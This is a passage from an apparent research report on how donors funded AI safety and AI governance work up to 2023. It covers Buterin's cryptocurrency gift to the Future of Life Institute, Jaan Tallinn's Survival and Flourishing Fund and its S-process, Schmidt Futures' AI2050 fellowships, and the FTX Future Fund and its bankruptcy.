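Over the two rounds, policy and strategy received $2.85 million of the $8.7 million granted, or 33%. At most about $8 million of that total came from the $10 million Musk pledged, and Open Philanthropy provided the rest. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $100,000 in general support, mainly to organise and run a call for technical research proposals, according to the grant page.

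After its second round in 2018, the institute announced no further grants programme of this kind until 2021. Donations to it fell from $2.7 million in 2018 to $481,825 in 2020, so it had little to give.

### How much of Buterin's gift became cash

Buterin invented Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. In August 2020, the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, sent him half of all the coins (Fortune, 2021). He gave many of them away in May 2021. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reported that the institute, which had started 2021 with $2.4 million, received coins that it later valued at $665.8 million.

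A gift like this is worth less than its market price on the day it is given, because selling a large share of a thinly traded coin pushes the price down, and the price may already be falling. Fortune raised the same doubt about coins that Buterin had given for COVID-19 relief in India.

The institute's accounts give a rough idea of what it raised from selling the coins. It recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If it sold all the coins that year and they accounted for the whole loss, it received about $542 million. But its year-end balance sheet, as posted on Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, includes $123.9 million in unspecified "other assets". If those were unsold coins, the cash raised in 2021 was nearer $418 million. Either way, the institute quickly converted most of the gift to cash. Its *2023 financial statement* lists only $28,400 in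 digital assets at the end of 2022.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Value of non-cash gifts when received, 2021 | 665.9 |
| Loss on asset sales, 2021 | −123.6 |
| Net assets at the end of 2021 | 537.1 |
| Loss on investments, 2022 | −150.8 |
| Grants to charitable organisations, 2022 | −372.7 |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

(Smaller items of income and spending account for the gaps between the rows.) The two years' losses total $274 million, about 41% of the gift's original value. That is more than four times the combined value of all the AI safety grants McAleese could find from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund over several years.

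### Where the money went before 2023

Most of the $372.7 million that the institute granted in a single year had not reached anyone who would spend it. The total would otherwise have made the institute by far the largest funder in the field. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation, both related to the institute. Kindora gives the year as 2025, but the recipients' figures place both transfers in 2022. That year, Lightcone had income of $163.3 million and spent nothing, according to Lucidodata's *LIGHTCONE FOUNDATION*, and the Future of Life Foundation received $25,025,000, according to Cause IQ.

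Those two transfers account for half of the $372.7 million. As for the rest, a spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the money had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later, so money in it no longer belongs to the donor but may not have paid for anything yet. In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute now describes part of the gift as an endowment. It also says Buterin attached no conditions and has no part in its decisions.

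In 2021, the institute gave $13.4 million to three American organisations. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which had managed the donor-advised fund for Musk's grants, got $10 million for charitable work in support of the institute's mission. The Improve the News Foundation got $3.25 million for tools to help people find out what is true. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, got $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. Only this last grant was clearly for AI governance, and it did not fund research. It was also less than half of what the institute had given Dafoe in 2018, when the institute was far poorer.

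The institute did announce a programme for new research. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) described a $25 million, multi-year fund to reduce existential risk, paid for by Buterin's gift. The programme opened with fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in "AI existential safety". According to *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre, doctoral students would receive $40,000 a year plus $10,000 a year for research costs. They had to be starting their doctorates in 2022, so the first of these fellows had worked for only a few months by the end of that year.

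The fellowships could cover research on how AI might cause a catastrophe, but they leaned towards technical work. Equivalent fellowships in policy and governance were still only planned in March 2022, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Future of Life Institute*. Kindora lists some grants that appear to be later and are closer to governance research, such as $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study what AI means for global risk. However, its dates are too unreliable to show that these grants were made before 2023.

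The one clear increase in governance work was inside the institute. It paid a director of US and international policy $124,136 in 2021, and by 2022 it also had a director of policy. Their job was to influence governments rather than to fund outside research on what governments should do. The $10 million sent to Silicon Valley is the largest unknown, because grants from a donor-advised fund appear under the name of the charity that holds it. Some of that money may have reached governance researchers before 2023, and about a quarter of it would have matched everything the 2015 competition gave to policy and strategy.

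## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference that led to Musk's gift, and he also gave directly to research groups. From 2019 he gave mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has a changing group of assessors advise donors on grant applications. The fund lists grants worth $44.8 million from 2019 to 2022, about 90% of them from Tallinn directly. Between 3% and 16% of the total went to AI governance, depending on how one counts organisations that also worked on other subjects.

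### Tallinn's fortune and his early gifts

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that he invested his Skype earnings in other technology companies, including DeepMind. A business publication put his fortune at $900 million in 2019. He kept most of it in cryptocurrency and preferred to donate the coins directly, because he would have owed capital gains tax if he had sold them first.

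Kahn traces Tallinn's worry about AI to his investment in DeepMind. In an onstage interview, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn instead credited blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself might quickly become impossible for anyone to switch off.

Tallinn's early giving worked like seed investment. When capable people wanted to reduce existential risk, he gave them a little money, and he gave more to those who stayed and got things done. Over about ten years he supported 10 to 20 organisations and projects, nearly all nonprofits.

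He also paid for some work on AI already in use. In 2018 and 2020 he gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London AI company in which he held shares, for research on problems such as bias and opaque decisions. He told Kahn that methods for understanding today's systems might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.

In 2017 Tallinn decided to give much more because he saw a significant chance that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI. If it didn't, any money he had left would be useless.

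### From BERI to a fund of his own

Tallinn needed somebody to run the grantmaking so that he could give on a larger scale. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at Berkeley, had founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017. BERI is a charity that provides free services to university research groups, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn asked whether BERI could help him too, and Critch agreed that Tallinn was more or less an institution.

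That December, Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. This was more than half of what Farquhar expected the whole AI safety field to spend in 2017, though BERI also funded work on other existential risks and made its grants over a longer period.

By 2018 Tallinn felt he couldn't easily give BERI more, because his donations would then make up too much of its funding. He didn't explain why that mattered. One likely reason is that an American public charity can lose that status if too much of its income comes from one person.

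BERI then gave up this part of its work. Critch set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, and in 2019 BERI gave it about $2 million that Tallinn had donated. The fund made 20 grants totaling $1.8 million that year from an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. None went to a group that worked mainly on AI governance.

The fund now describes itself as a "virtual fund". It runs the application rounds, and donors such as Tallinn decide how much to give and pay most of the grants themselves.

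### A pledge tied to the price of ether

Tallinn publicly pledged to make a minimum amount of grants over the five years to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (2020). He reported in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021) that his first-year grants came to $4.3 million, about twice his minimum for that year.

Tallinn calculated the minimum as 20,000 times the year's lowest price of one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain (*Jaan Tallinn’s 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, 2022). That price was $718.11 in 2021, so the minimum was $14.4 million. The figures for 2022 come from *Jaan Tallinn’s 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023).

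| Year | Minimum | Given |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $2m | $4.3m |
| 2021 | $14.4m | $22m |
| 2022 | $19.9m | $23m |

These totals are meant to cover only "endpoint grants", which go to whoever does the work. Tallinn warned that his 2021 total included $1.9 million for organizations that pass money on, so some of that money may not count. Even without the full $1.9 million, he would still be well above his minimum.

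The formula suited a donor whose wealth was in cryptocurrency. His obligation rose when he was richer, and because he used the year's lowest price, a brief peak couldn't commit him to more than he could afford. It also tied the money available to research groups to a volatile market. His minimum grew about sevenfold between 2020 and 2021, for reasons unrelated to the number of good projects. The fund's grants more than tripled in the same year.

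Tallinn gave $49 million over the three years. The fund's table lists $40 million in grants under his name, so roughly a fifth of his giving is not in it. Timing may explain some of the gap, since he counted grants once he had made them and the fund lists recommendations by round.

### How the S-process divides the money

The fund calls its five-step method the S-process, for "simulation process". A round had five or six assessors, called recommenders. Tallinn listed people he thought would do the job well and chose from the list partly at random. He explained the method in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021).

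1. Each assessor estimates how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. Three numbers define the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between.
2. The assessors look at one another's ratings, argue about the differences and revise their own. They don't have to agree.
3. Each funder follows the arguments and draws similar curves for the assessors, showing how much it is worth to let each person direct a further dollar.
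4. Software hands out the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step it picks the assessor whom the funder most wants to trust with the next $1,000, and gives the money to the applicant whom that assessor values most at that point. The grant lowers the value of any further money to the same applicant.
5. The funders look at the result and can change it.

The assessors don't know how much money they will control, so their ratings need to make sense for both small and large budgets.

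In an invented example, Ann and Ben are assessing two applicants, a project on verifying AI treaties and a fellowship scheme. The treaty project could use up to $100,000 and the fellowships up to $200,000. The value of a further dollar starts at the figure below and falls in a straight line, reaching zero at those amounts.

| Value of the first dollar | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty project | 10 | 0 |
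| Fellowship scheme | 6 | 6 |

The funder has $100,000 and trusts Ann and Ben equally, so the software alternates between them. Ann's money goes to the treaty project and Ben's goes to the fellowships. The money runs out when each applicant has $50,000. At that point, Ann values another dollar for the treaty project at 5, while both she and Ben value another dollar for the fellowships at 4.5, so she never has a reason to switch.

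If the funder had instead averaged the two assessors' scores, the treaty project would have started at 5 and the fellowships at 6, and the treaty project would have received $25,000. If the funder had required both assessors to see some value in a grant, the treaty project would have received nothing. The S-process gives it $50,000 because Ann is keen on it. Ben's opinion of it makes no difference, and he affects the result only through his share of the budget. If the funder had let him direct $80,000 and Ann $20,000, the treaty project would have received $20,000.

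The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour applicants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", according to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In 2020 each assessor could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the fund's rules still let a funder make the grant.

Ann can't get more for her favourite by doubling all her scores, because the software only compares them with each other. But if she also likes the fellowships and learns in discussion that Ben will pay for them, she can gain by marking them down and saving her share for something he won't support.

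Applicants have a reason to ask for a lot. Suppose the treaty project could use only $50,000, and Ann still valued its first dollar at 10. The value of further money would then fall twice as fast, so Ann would move some of her share to the fellowships, and the treaty project would get about $30,000. It would get more by persuading Ann that it could use $100,000, even if it needed only $50,000. Assessors could partly correct for this by bending the curve.

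For an unfamiliar subject like AI governance, it is much easier to find one convinced assessor than a panel that agrees. Amodei had been a convinced assessor on the Future of Life Institute's panel in 2015, but he had to win over the other reviewers. The S-process helped other unusual causes just as much. In 2021 and 2022, the fund's grants included $103,000 for a foundation that works on preserving people after death and $482,000 for a group that wants people to have more children.

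### The governance grants

The fund's table lists nearly every grant as "general support", so it doesn't show how much of each grant paid for work on AI governance. The list below sorts recipients by whether they worked mainly on AI governance. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the table combines grants from all the fund's donors.

| Recipient | AI governance | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
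|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | mainly | 0 | 0 | 861 | 0 | 861 |
| The Future Society | mainly | 0 | 197 | 0 | 84 | 281 |
| Research on AI & International Relations | mainly | 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Alpenglow | partly | 0 | 0 | 1,898 | 908 | 2,806 |
| AI Impacts | partly | 70 | 60 | 303 | 546 | 979 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | partly | 90 | 349 | 48 | 15 | 502 |
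| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | partly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 381 | 381 |
| Legal Priorities Project | partly | 0 | 0 | 265 | 115 | 380 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | partly | 90 | 20 | 182 | 0 | 292 |
| Modeling Cooperation | unclear | 50 | 74 | 83 | 83 | 290 |
| SaferAI | unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 214 | 214 |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | partly | 0 | 0 | 171 | 0 | 171 |
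| Project AI Clarity | unclear | 0 | 0 | 103 | 0 | 103 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | partly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total of the above | | 300 | 700 | 3,948 | 2,356 | 7,304 |
| All the fund's grants | | 1,800 | 5,425 | 19,365 | 18,222 | 44,812 |

The three recipients that worked mainly on AI governance received $1.18 million, or 2.6% of the total. Adding everything marked "partly" or "unclear" raises the share to 16%. Counting half of that added money gives about 9%, which is probably closer to the truth but is still a guess.

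Alpenglow accounts for more of the uncertainty than any other recipient. It is a British think tank now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the fund used both names for it in 2023. It advises on extreme risks, including pandemics as well as AI, so counting all of its $2.8 million as AI governance would be wrong. The parliamentary group is also doubtful, because its purpose was to influence politicians rather than to do research.

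The list leaves out general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, though some of that money may have supported governance work. It also leaves out Tallinn's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, which chose its own grantees.

The second round of 2021 was the best for groups devoted to AI governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI received $591,000 and the project on AI and international relations $34,000, together 6.5% of the $9.6 million that the funders gave. Including Alpenglow's $885,000, the share was 16%. The two largest grants, of more than $1.2 million each, went to the Long-Term Future Fund and to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing suffering on a vast scale. That centre did some research on AI and conflict, so a generous count could include part of its grant.

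In 2022 the share going to groups that worked mainly on AI governance fell to 0.5%. The Centre for the Governance of AI got nothing that year, while two technical groups, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, received $3.5 million between them. The fund's table doesn't list rejected applications, so the centre may not have applied.

Over four years, the fund's grants that were clearly for governance came to less than half of the $2.85 million that the Future of Life Institute's two competitions gave to policy and strategy. The comparison is a little unfair to Tallinn, because many of the institute's awards were for present-day problems, and groups like Alpenglow could spend the fund's general support on whatever seemed most useful.

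### How far it was independent of Open Philanthropy

Before 2023, the fund was almost entirely separate from Open Philanthropy financially. Tallinn gave $40.2 million of the $44.8 million directly. Another $3.1 million came from the fund's own account, which BERI had started with his donations. If all of that money was originally his, he supplied 97% of the total.

Most of the rest came from Jed McCaleb, who put about $250,000 into each of the four rounds of 2020 and 2021, or $993,000 in all. He mostly spread his money across applicants that Tallinn also supported. His grants included $30,000 to The Future Society and $17,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, so he made little difference to governance research. The Casey and Family Foundation added $500,000, all for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. By 2022 Tallinn was the only funder left.

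Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $403,890 in July 2017 for BERI's own running costs and its work with a Berkeley research centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Nothing suggests that any of this money reached Tallinn's grants programme.

The separation has since ended, and Moskovitz now gives through the fund too. The Oxford China Policy Lab got $10,000 from Tallinn in 2022. In the fund's 2026 round, it is set to receive $1,246,000 from Moskovitz and $149,000 from Tallinn, plus up to $206,000 more if it raises matching money elsewhere.

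The assessors' independence is harder to judge because many chose to stay anonymous. Three of the six in the second round of 2021 gave their names: Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz. A year later, three of six again did so, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). Habryka was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, working with its chair, Asya Bergal. That fund, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, received $1.4 million from Tallinn in a round that Habryka helped assess. The rules barred assessors from directing money to applicants with whom they had a conflict of interest, but other panel members could still direct money to those applicants.

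Tallinn, rather than Open Philanthropy, still had control. He chose the assessors, decided how far to trust each one and could overrule the result. But the people he trusted belonged to the same small circles as Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Years later, in a comment under *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), he said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there.

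Tallinn and Open Philanthropy supported many of the same organisations. In the second half of 2020, Tallinn's largest grant was $779,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy continued to fund that year. He also gave $347,000 to the Future of Life Institute, which, according to Good Ventures, had received general support from Open Philanthropy in 2019. Tallinn was supporting such groups before Open Philanthropy entered the field, so the overlap doesn't mean that he was following it.

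The overlap was especially large in governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI received 73% of the money that the fund gave to groups working mainly on AI governance, and Open Philanthropy had supported the same team since Dafoe was at Yale. Tallinn's grants made the centre less dependent on one donor, which helps any group that has to plan salaries. They did less to help researchers whom Open Philanthropy had turned down, because other such groups received only $315,000 in four years.

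## Two large programmes of 2022: Schmidt Futures' AI2050 and the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, two programmes opened within a fortnight of each other, each with far more money to give than Tallinn had given in the previous two years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy committed $125 million over five years to AI2050, which awards fellowships to academics. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the money for the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Neither programme did much for governance research. AI2050 has lasted, but most of its first fellows worked on something other than catastrophic risk. The Future Fund's staff put that risk near the centre of their plans, but the fund collapsed in November 2022.

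### AI2050 and its hard problems

The Schmidts founded Schmidt Futures in 2017 to manage their giving, with a main office in New York and others in Washington and London, according to the EA Forum's *Schmidt Futures*. It mostly looked for talented people to support, and in 2019 it committed $1 billion to scholarships and other help for gifted young people. It had also funded a few groups close to effective altruism, such as the forecasting site Metaculus, so its staff knew something about the network that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn supported.

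AI2050 applied the same approach to AI. Eric Schmidt co-chaired it with James Manyika, an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. Schmidt Futures explained at the launch that the co-chairs asked researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and then to consider which problems people must have solved to get there. Manyika compiled a list of such problems to guide the awards. They included bias, misuse, geopolitical conflict and the scientific limits of the technology, according to Arab News' *Ex-Google Eric Schmidt launches $125m fund to back AI research* (2022).

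The list has changed since. In the version of June 2023, Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* has ten entries, and three of them bear on catastrophic risk or its governance:

- Problem 3 is how to keep increasingly capable AI safe and under control. Its examples include systems that improve themselves, and catastrophic risks.
- Problem 8 is how countries and companies compete and cooperate over AI. It covers races that sacrifice safety, treaties whose terms outsiders can verify, and stable government of the arrival of artificial general intelligence.
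- Problem 9 is whether political institutions can keep up with the technology.

Problem 8 is very close to Dafoe's agenda. It would have suited a proposal like the one that won him $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to study the verification of agreements. But the first problem on the list is to make AI more capable, up to and including artificial general intelligence, and others deal with jobs, health and the climate. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could think that some of this work would bring the danger closer. No problem had a fixed share of the money, so how much governance research received depended on whom the programme chose.

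Researchers couldn't apply for AI2050 fellowships. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes a closed nomination process for both kinds, one for established leaders and the other for postdoctoral researchers and academics without tenure. (Schmidt Sciences, a charity that grew out of Schmidt Futures, now runs the programme.) Nomination avoids the long applications that had put some professors off the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, but it favours people whom a nominator already knows, which is a disadvantage for a subject with few professors.

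### What the fellows of 2022 worked on

Schmidt Futures named five senior fellows at the launch and 15 early-career fellows that November. It set aside up to $4 million for the early-career fellows, with a maximum of $300,000 each over two years, according to Schmidt Futures (2022). Fifteen awards at the maximum would have cost $4.5 million, so some had to be smaller.

Two of the 15 are listed under the hard problem "Governance". One, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, planned to bring together 40 randomly selected members of the American public to learn about high-risk AI systems and debate how to govern them, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile of her. The assembly was to meet for eight sessions. Her award was worth up to $200,000, according to the Maxwell School's *Baobao Zhang Joins First Cohort of AI2050 Early Career Fellows*. The other was John Zerilli, a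 philosopher then at Edinburgh. Schmidt Sciences' profile of him describes a project on what the spread of data means for legitimacy, rights and democracy.

They were two of the 20 fellows, or 10%. If Zerilli received the maximum, their awards came to $500,000, or 12.5% of the money for early-career fellows. The Future of Life Institute had given almost the same amount to its two governance projects in 2018, out of a round of only $2 million.

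A broader count could add John Tasioulas, a senior fellow and legal philosopher at Oxford, raising the share of fellows to 15%. According to his Schmidt Sciences profile, he planned to propose new human rights for the age of AI and guidelines for developers on how to respect them. None of the three projects was mainly about transformative AI, although Zhang's method might well work for it, since an assembly that can deliberate about a risky hiring or medical system can presumably deliberate about a more dangerous one.

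The fellows whose work was closest to catastrophic risk were computer scientists. Stuart Russell, a senior fellow who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wanted to build general-purpose AI from parts that people can interpret and prove safe. Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT planned systems that stay uncertain about what people want and adjust as they gain more influence over the world, according to his Schmidt Sciences profile. Both projects are safety research rather than governance research.

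The labels are a poor guide to what each project studied. In its profiles, Schmidt Sciences lists Stuart Russell's project under "Capabilities" and Karina Vold's under "Alignment", the usual word for making AI pursue the goals people intend. But Vold, a philosopher at Toronto, was studying how AI could help people learn and make discoveries. Three others are labelled "Assurance", among them Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon, who worked on making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions and had earlier held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Work like hers may help with catastrophic risk, but many people would fund it for ordinary commercial reasons.

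The EA Forum's page on Schmidt Futures describes AI2050 as a $125 million programme for AI safety researchers, but only a few of the first 20 fellows did work that Farquhar would have counted as AI safety. Counting the whole sum as AI safety funding would therefore badly overstate the field's resources. The commitment averages $25 million a year, nearly three times Farquhar's forecast for all AI safety spending in 2017.

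### Schmidt and national security

Eric Schmidt also worked on AI policy in ways largely separate from fellowships. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. In October 2021, he and Wendy Schmidt formed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that recommends ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI and other technologies change its security and economy. That December they set up a programme at Yale on AI, emerging technologies and "national power".

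Some of this work shares its subject with research on transformative AI. War between great powers was one of Dafoe's four catastrophes, and studying it requires studying the competition between the United States and China. Open Philanthropy was paying the Georgetown centre partly to improve official advice on that competition. The Schmidts' project differed from most catastrophic-risk research in its stated purpose, which was to help one side do well.

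The two aims can conflict. A recommendation that helps American companies move faster might keep the lead with a country that takes safety seriously, or it might persuade China to speed up and both sides to cut corners. This is an example of Muehlhauser's "sign uncertainty", and it is especially awkward because the same donors were also supporting AI2050, whose list includes avoiding such races. Some of the competitiveness work may have helped, but it should not be counted as money for governing transformative AI without looking at each project.

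Schmidt's roles also created potential conflicts of interest. He had led Google, he chaired a public commission on AI policy, and he then funded a private body to make recommendations on much the same subject. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2022) noted that his co-chair at AI2050 was Google's head of technology and society. A serving executive of a leading AI developer therefore compiled the list that guided grants for independent AI research, including research on governing companies like his own. Because nominations were closed, outsiders couldn't see whom the programme had passed over.

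The awards show no obvious bias towards the industry. Russell presented his project as an alternative to deep learning, the method behind the main systems at Google and its rivals. In 2023 Tasioulas co-wrote a newspaper article on six ways to contain AI. The list itself includes the governance of the most capable systems. This evidence doesn't show what a funder with no ties to Google would have chosen, and a donor can shape a field as easily by leaving questions unfunded as by asking for particular answers.

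### How the Future Fund gave money away

The Future Fund belonged to the FTX Foundation. According to the fund's launch announcement, Bankman-Fried was its main donor, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. All four depended on FTX and its sister trading firm, so their donations effectively came from one source.

Nick Beckstead ran the fund with three others, including the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. They thought they could spend up to $1 billion in 2022 if they found enough good projects. Their outlook was close to Open Philanthropy's, and they copied its rule that universities could add no more than 10% to a grant for overheads. They differed from Open Philanthropy mostly in how they wanted to find projects, and they meant to spend the year testing ways to do it.

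By mid-June 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its June update. The table shows how each method contributed. The staff's AI figures are the total minus the other two rows, and the amounts don't add up exactly because the fund rounded them.

| Method | All grants | Amount | AI grants | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
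| Open call | 69 | $26m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff | 25 | $73m | 1 | about $4m |
| Total | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

More than 1,700 people applied during the three-week open call, and the fund accepted 4% of them. A first reviewer scored every application out of ten, and about a fifth scored six or more. The fund paid for 18% of that group, or roughly 61 projects, which made up nearly nine in ten of the winners. A commenter under the launch announcement had worried that a small team reading short proposals quickly would rely on applicants' reputations. The scores don't prove that this happened, but they show that selection depended heavily on a quick first judgement.

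Universities struggled to move as fast as the fund. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university couldn't confirm the FTX Foundation's tax-exempt status, as state law and university rules required before it could accept the lower overhead. Staff at other universities asked for an address or a full legal name. The questions were routine, and nobody asking them seems to have suspected fraud.

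The staff had hoped the call would attract founders from the technology industry who had never worked on these problems, but few applied. Most of the applications they liked were from people already working in the fund's areas of interest or in the effective altruism community. The staff judged that the call had taken more time than it was worth and didn't plan to repeat it soon.

The Future Fund's staff were much happier with regranting. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 part-time grantmakers, or regrantors, each with their own budget. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars and over $100 million set aside for them. Staff checked each recommendation from a regrantor for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours.

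Regranting put more trust in one enthusiastic person than Tallinn's S-process did. Tallinn's assessors had to hear one another's objections, whereas a regrantor only had to pass a check by the fund's staff. The fund also paid regrantors partly according to how much they gave, which rewarded spending, though it considered the quality of their grants too. Even so, more than half of them had made no grants by June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

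Regrantors directed less than a quarter of the Future Fund's money overall but more than half of its AI money. Almost half of the regrantors' AI money was a $5 million grant to the nonprofit Ought to build a research assistant based on a language model. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000, and many were much smaller, such as a few thousand dollars for a student's summer research.

### The governance grants

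Two of the grants the fund described in June were clearly connected to AI governance. The larger was $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, to employ a researcher and an assistant for three years. They were to work on both AI policy and high-skilled immigration, so only part of the money was for AI. The other was up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to repeat its 2016 survey of AI researchers, then analyse and publish the results. The survey is forecasting rather than policy research, but governance researchers rely on such forecasts to estimate how long governments have to prepare.

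These grants total $1.25 million, about 6% of the $20 million for AI. If only half of the Federation's grant is counted, the share is just under 4%. The fund chose these examples from a longer list, so other governance grants may be missing from the count. It also spent $2 million on relations between great powers, some of which may have concerned AI.

The AI total kept growing over the summer. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimated from the fund's database that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. If the same 6% went to governance, that would be about $2 million, though this assumes the later grants resembled the fund's own examples from the spring. The database also changed over time, and one reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to a charity incubator, visible at the end of August, had since disappeared from the website.

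Even so, $32 million in about five months was a lot for this field. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. Governance received so little of the Future Fund's money partly because of how the fund made grants. Regrantors could easily support a student or a programmer whose work they understood. A policy institute with several staff needed a larger grant, and someone had to judge whether its advice might do harm. The fund's own staff gave out about two-thirds of the money in grants of $500,000 or more, but spent it mainly on other causes. They gave $15 million to the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, where, as Fortune (2022) noted, MacAskill and Beckstead were also advisers.

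### What the bankruptcy did to the grants

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned at about the same time, in a public letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" and that they had "fundamental questions" about whether the businesses that supplied the money were legitimate. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his trading firm, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

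Grantees who had been promised money but had not received it suffered first, and those who had rearranged their lives most quickly had the most to lose. In June the fund had proudly described a Berkeley law student who chose biosecurity policy work over a pending law firm offer because the fund approved his grant within 24 hours, although a slower decision would have left him time to keep the other offer open.

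Grantees could also lose money they had already received. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover, or "claw back", gifts the company made while insolvent in the two years before it filed. Even recipients who did nothing wrong may have to return the money, because they gave the company nothing of value in exchange. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years. Early in 2023, some grantees were trying to return their money before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), which drew on a Reuters report.

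McAleese stopped his count at the start of August because, by his account, many donations made after 11 August had to be returned. That date is about 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, and 90 days is the usual limit for recovering ordinary payments to creditors, but gifts made earlier could still be recovered. His $32 million is therefore a better estimate of what the fund had awarded by August than of what researchers eventually kept, and he warned that it might be too high for a similar reason.

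Open Philanthropy had criticised the Future of Life Institute for paying multi-year grants one year at a time. If a donor that pays this way goes bankrupt, the researcher loses the remaining years of funding. A researcher who was paid in full at the start has the whole sum, but may have to set it aside in case the bankruptcy estate tries to recover it. Neither can safely promise an assistant a three-year job, which the Federation of American Scientists' grant was meant to fund.

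No new donor of similar size replaced the Future Fund in 2023, and most of the remaining money came from existing funders. McAleese's figures for that year include $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and roughly $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $18 million for all causes in 2022, so its support for AI safety rose by at least $12 million, more than a third of what the Future Fund had awarded by August. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since public interest in AI grew quickly in 2023. Tallinn also supplied most of the money for Lightspeed Grants, a new $5 million scheme that McAleese included in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total.

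A group with several supporters, such as AI Impacts, could get through the year. The Future Fund had promised it up to $250,000 for its survey, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $546,000 in 2022 and $341,000 in 2023. A group that had started in spring 2022 with the Future Fund as its only donor had no similar support.

### A lasting programme and a brief one

In the summer of 2022, a governance researcher looking for funding had a better chance with the Future Fund than with AI2050. The Future Fund's staff already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so applicants didn't have to persuade them. Over 100 people could also recommend grants. AI2050 had named five fellows by then and accepted no applications. It chose individual academics, so it was little help to an independent institute that needed to cover its operating costs.

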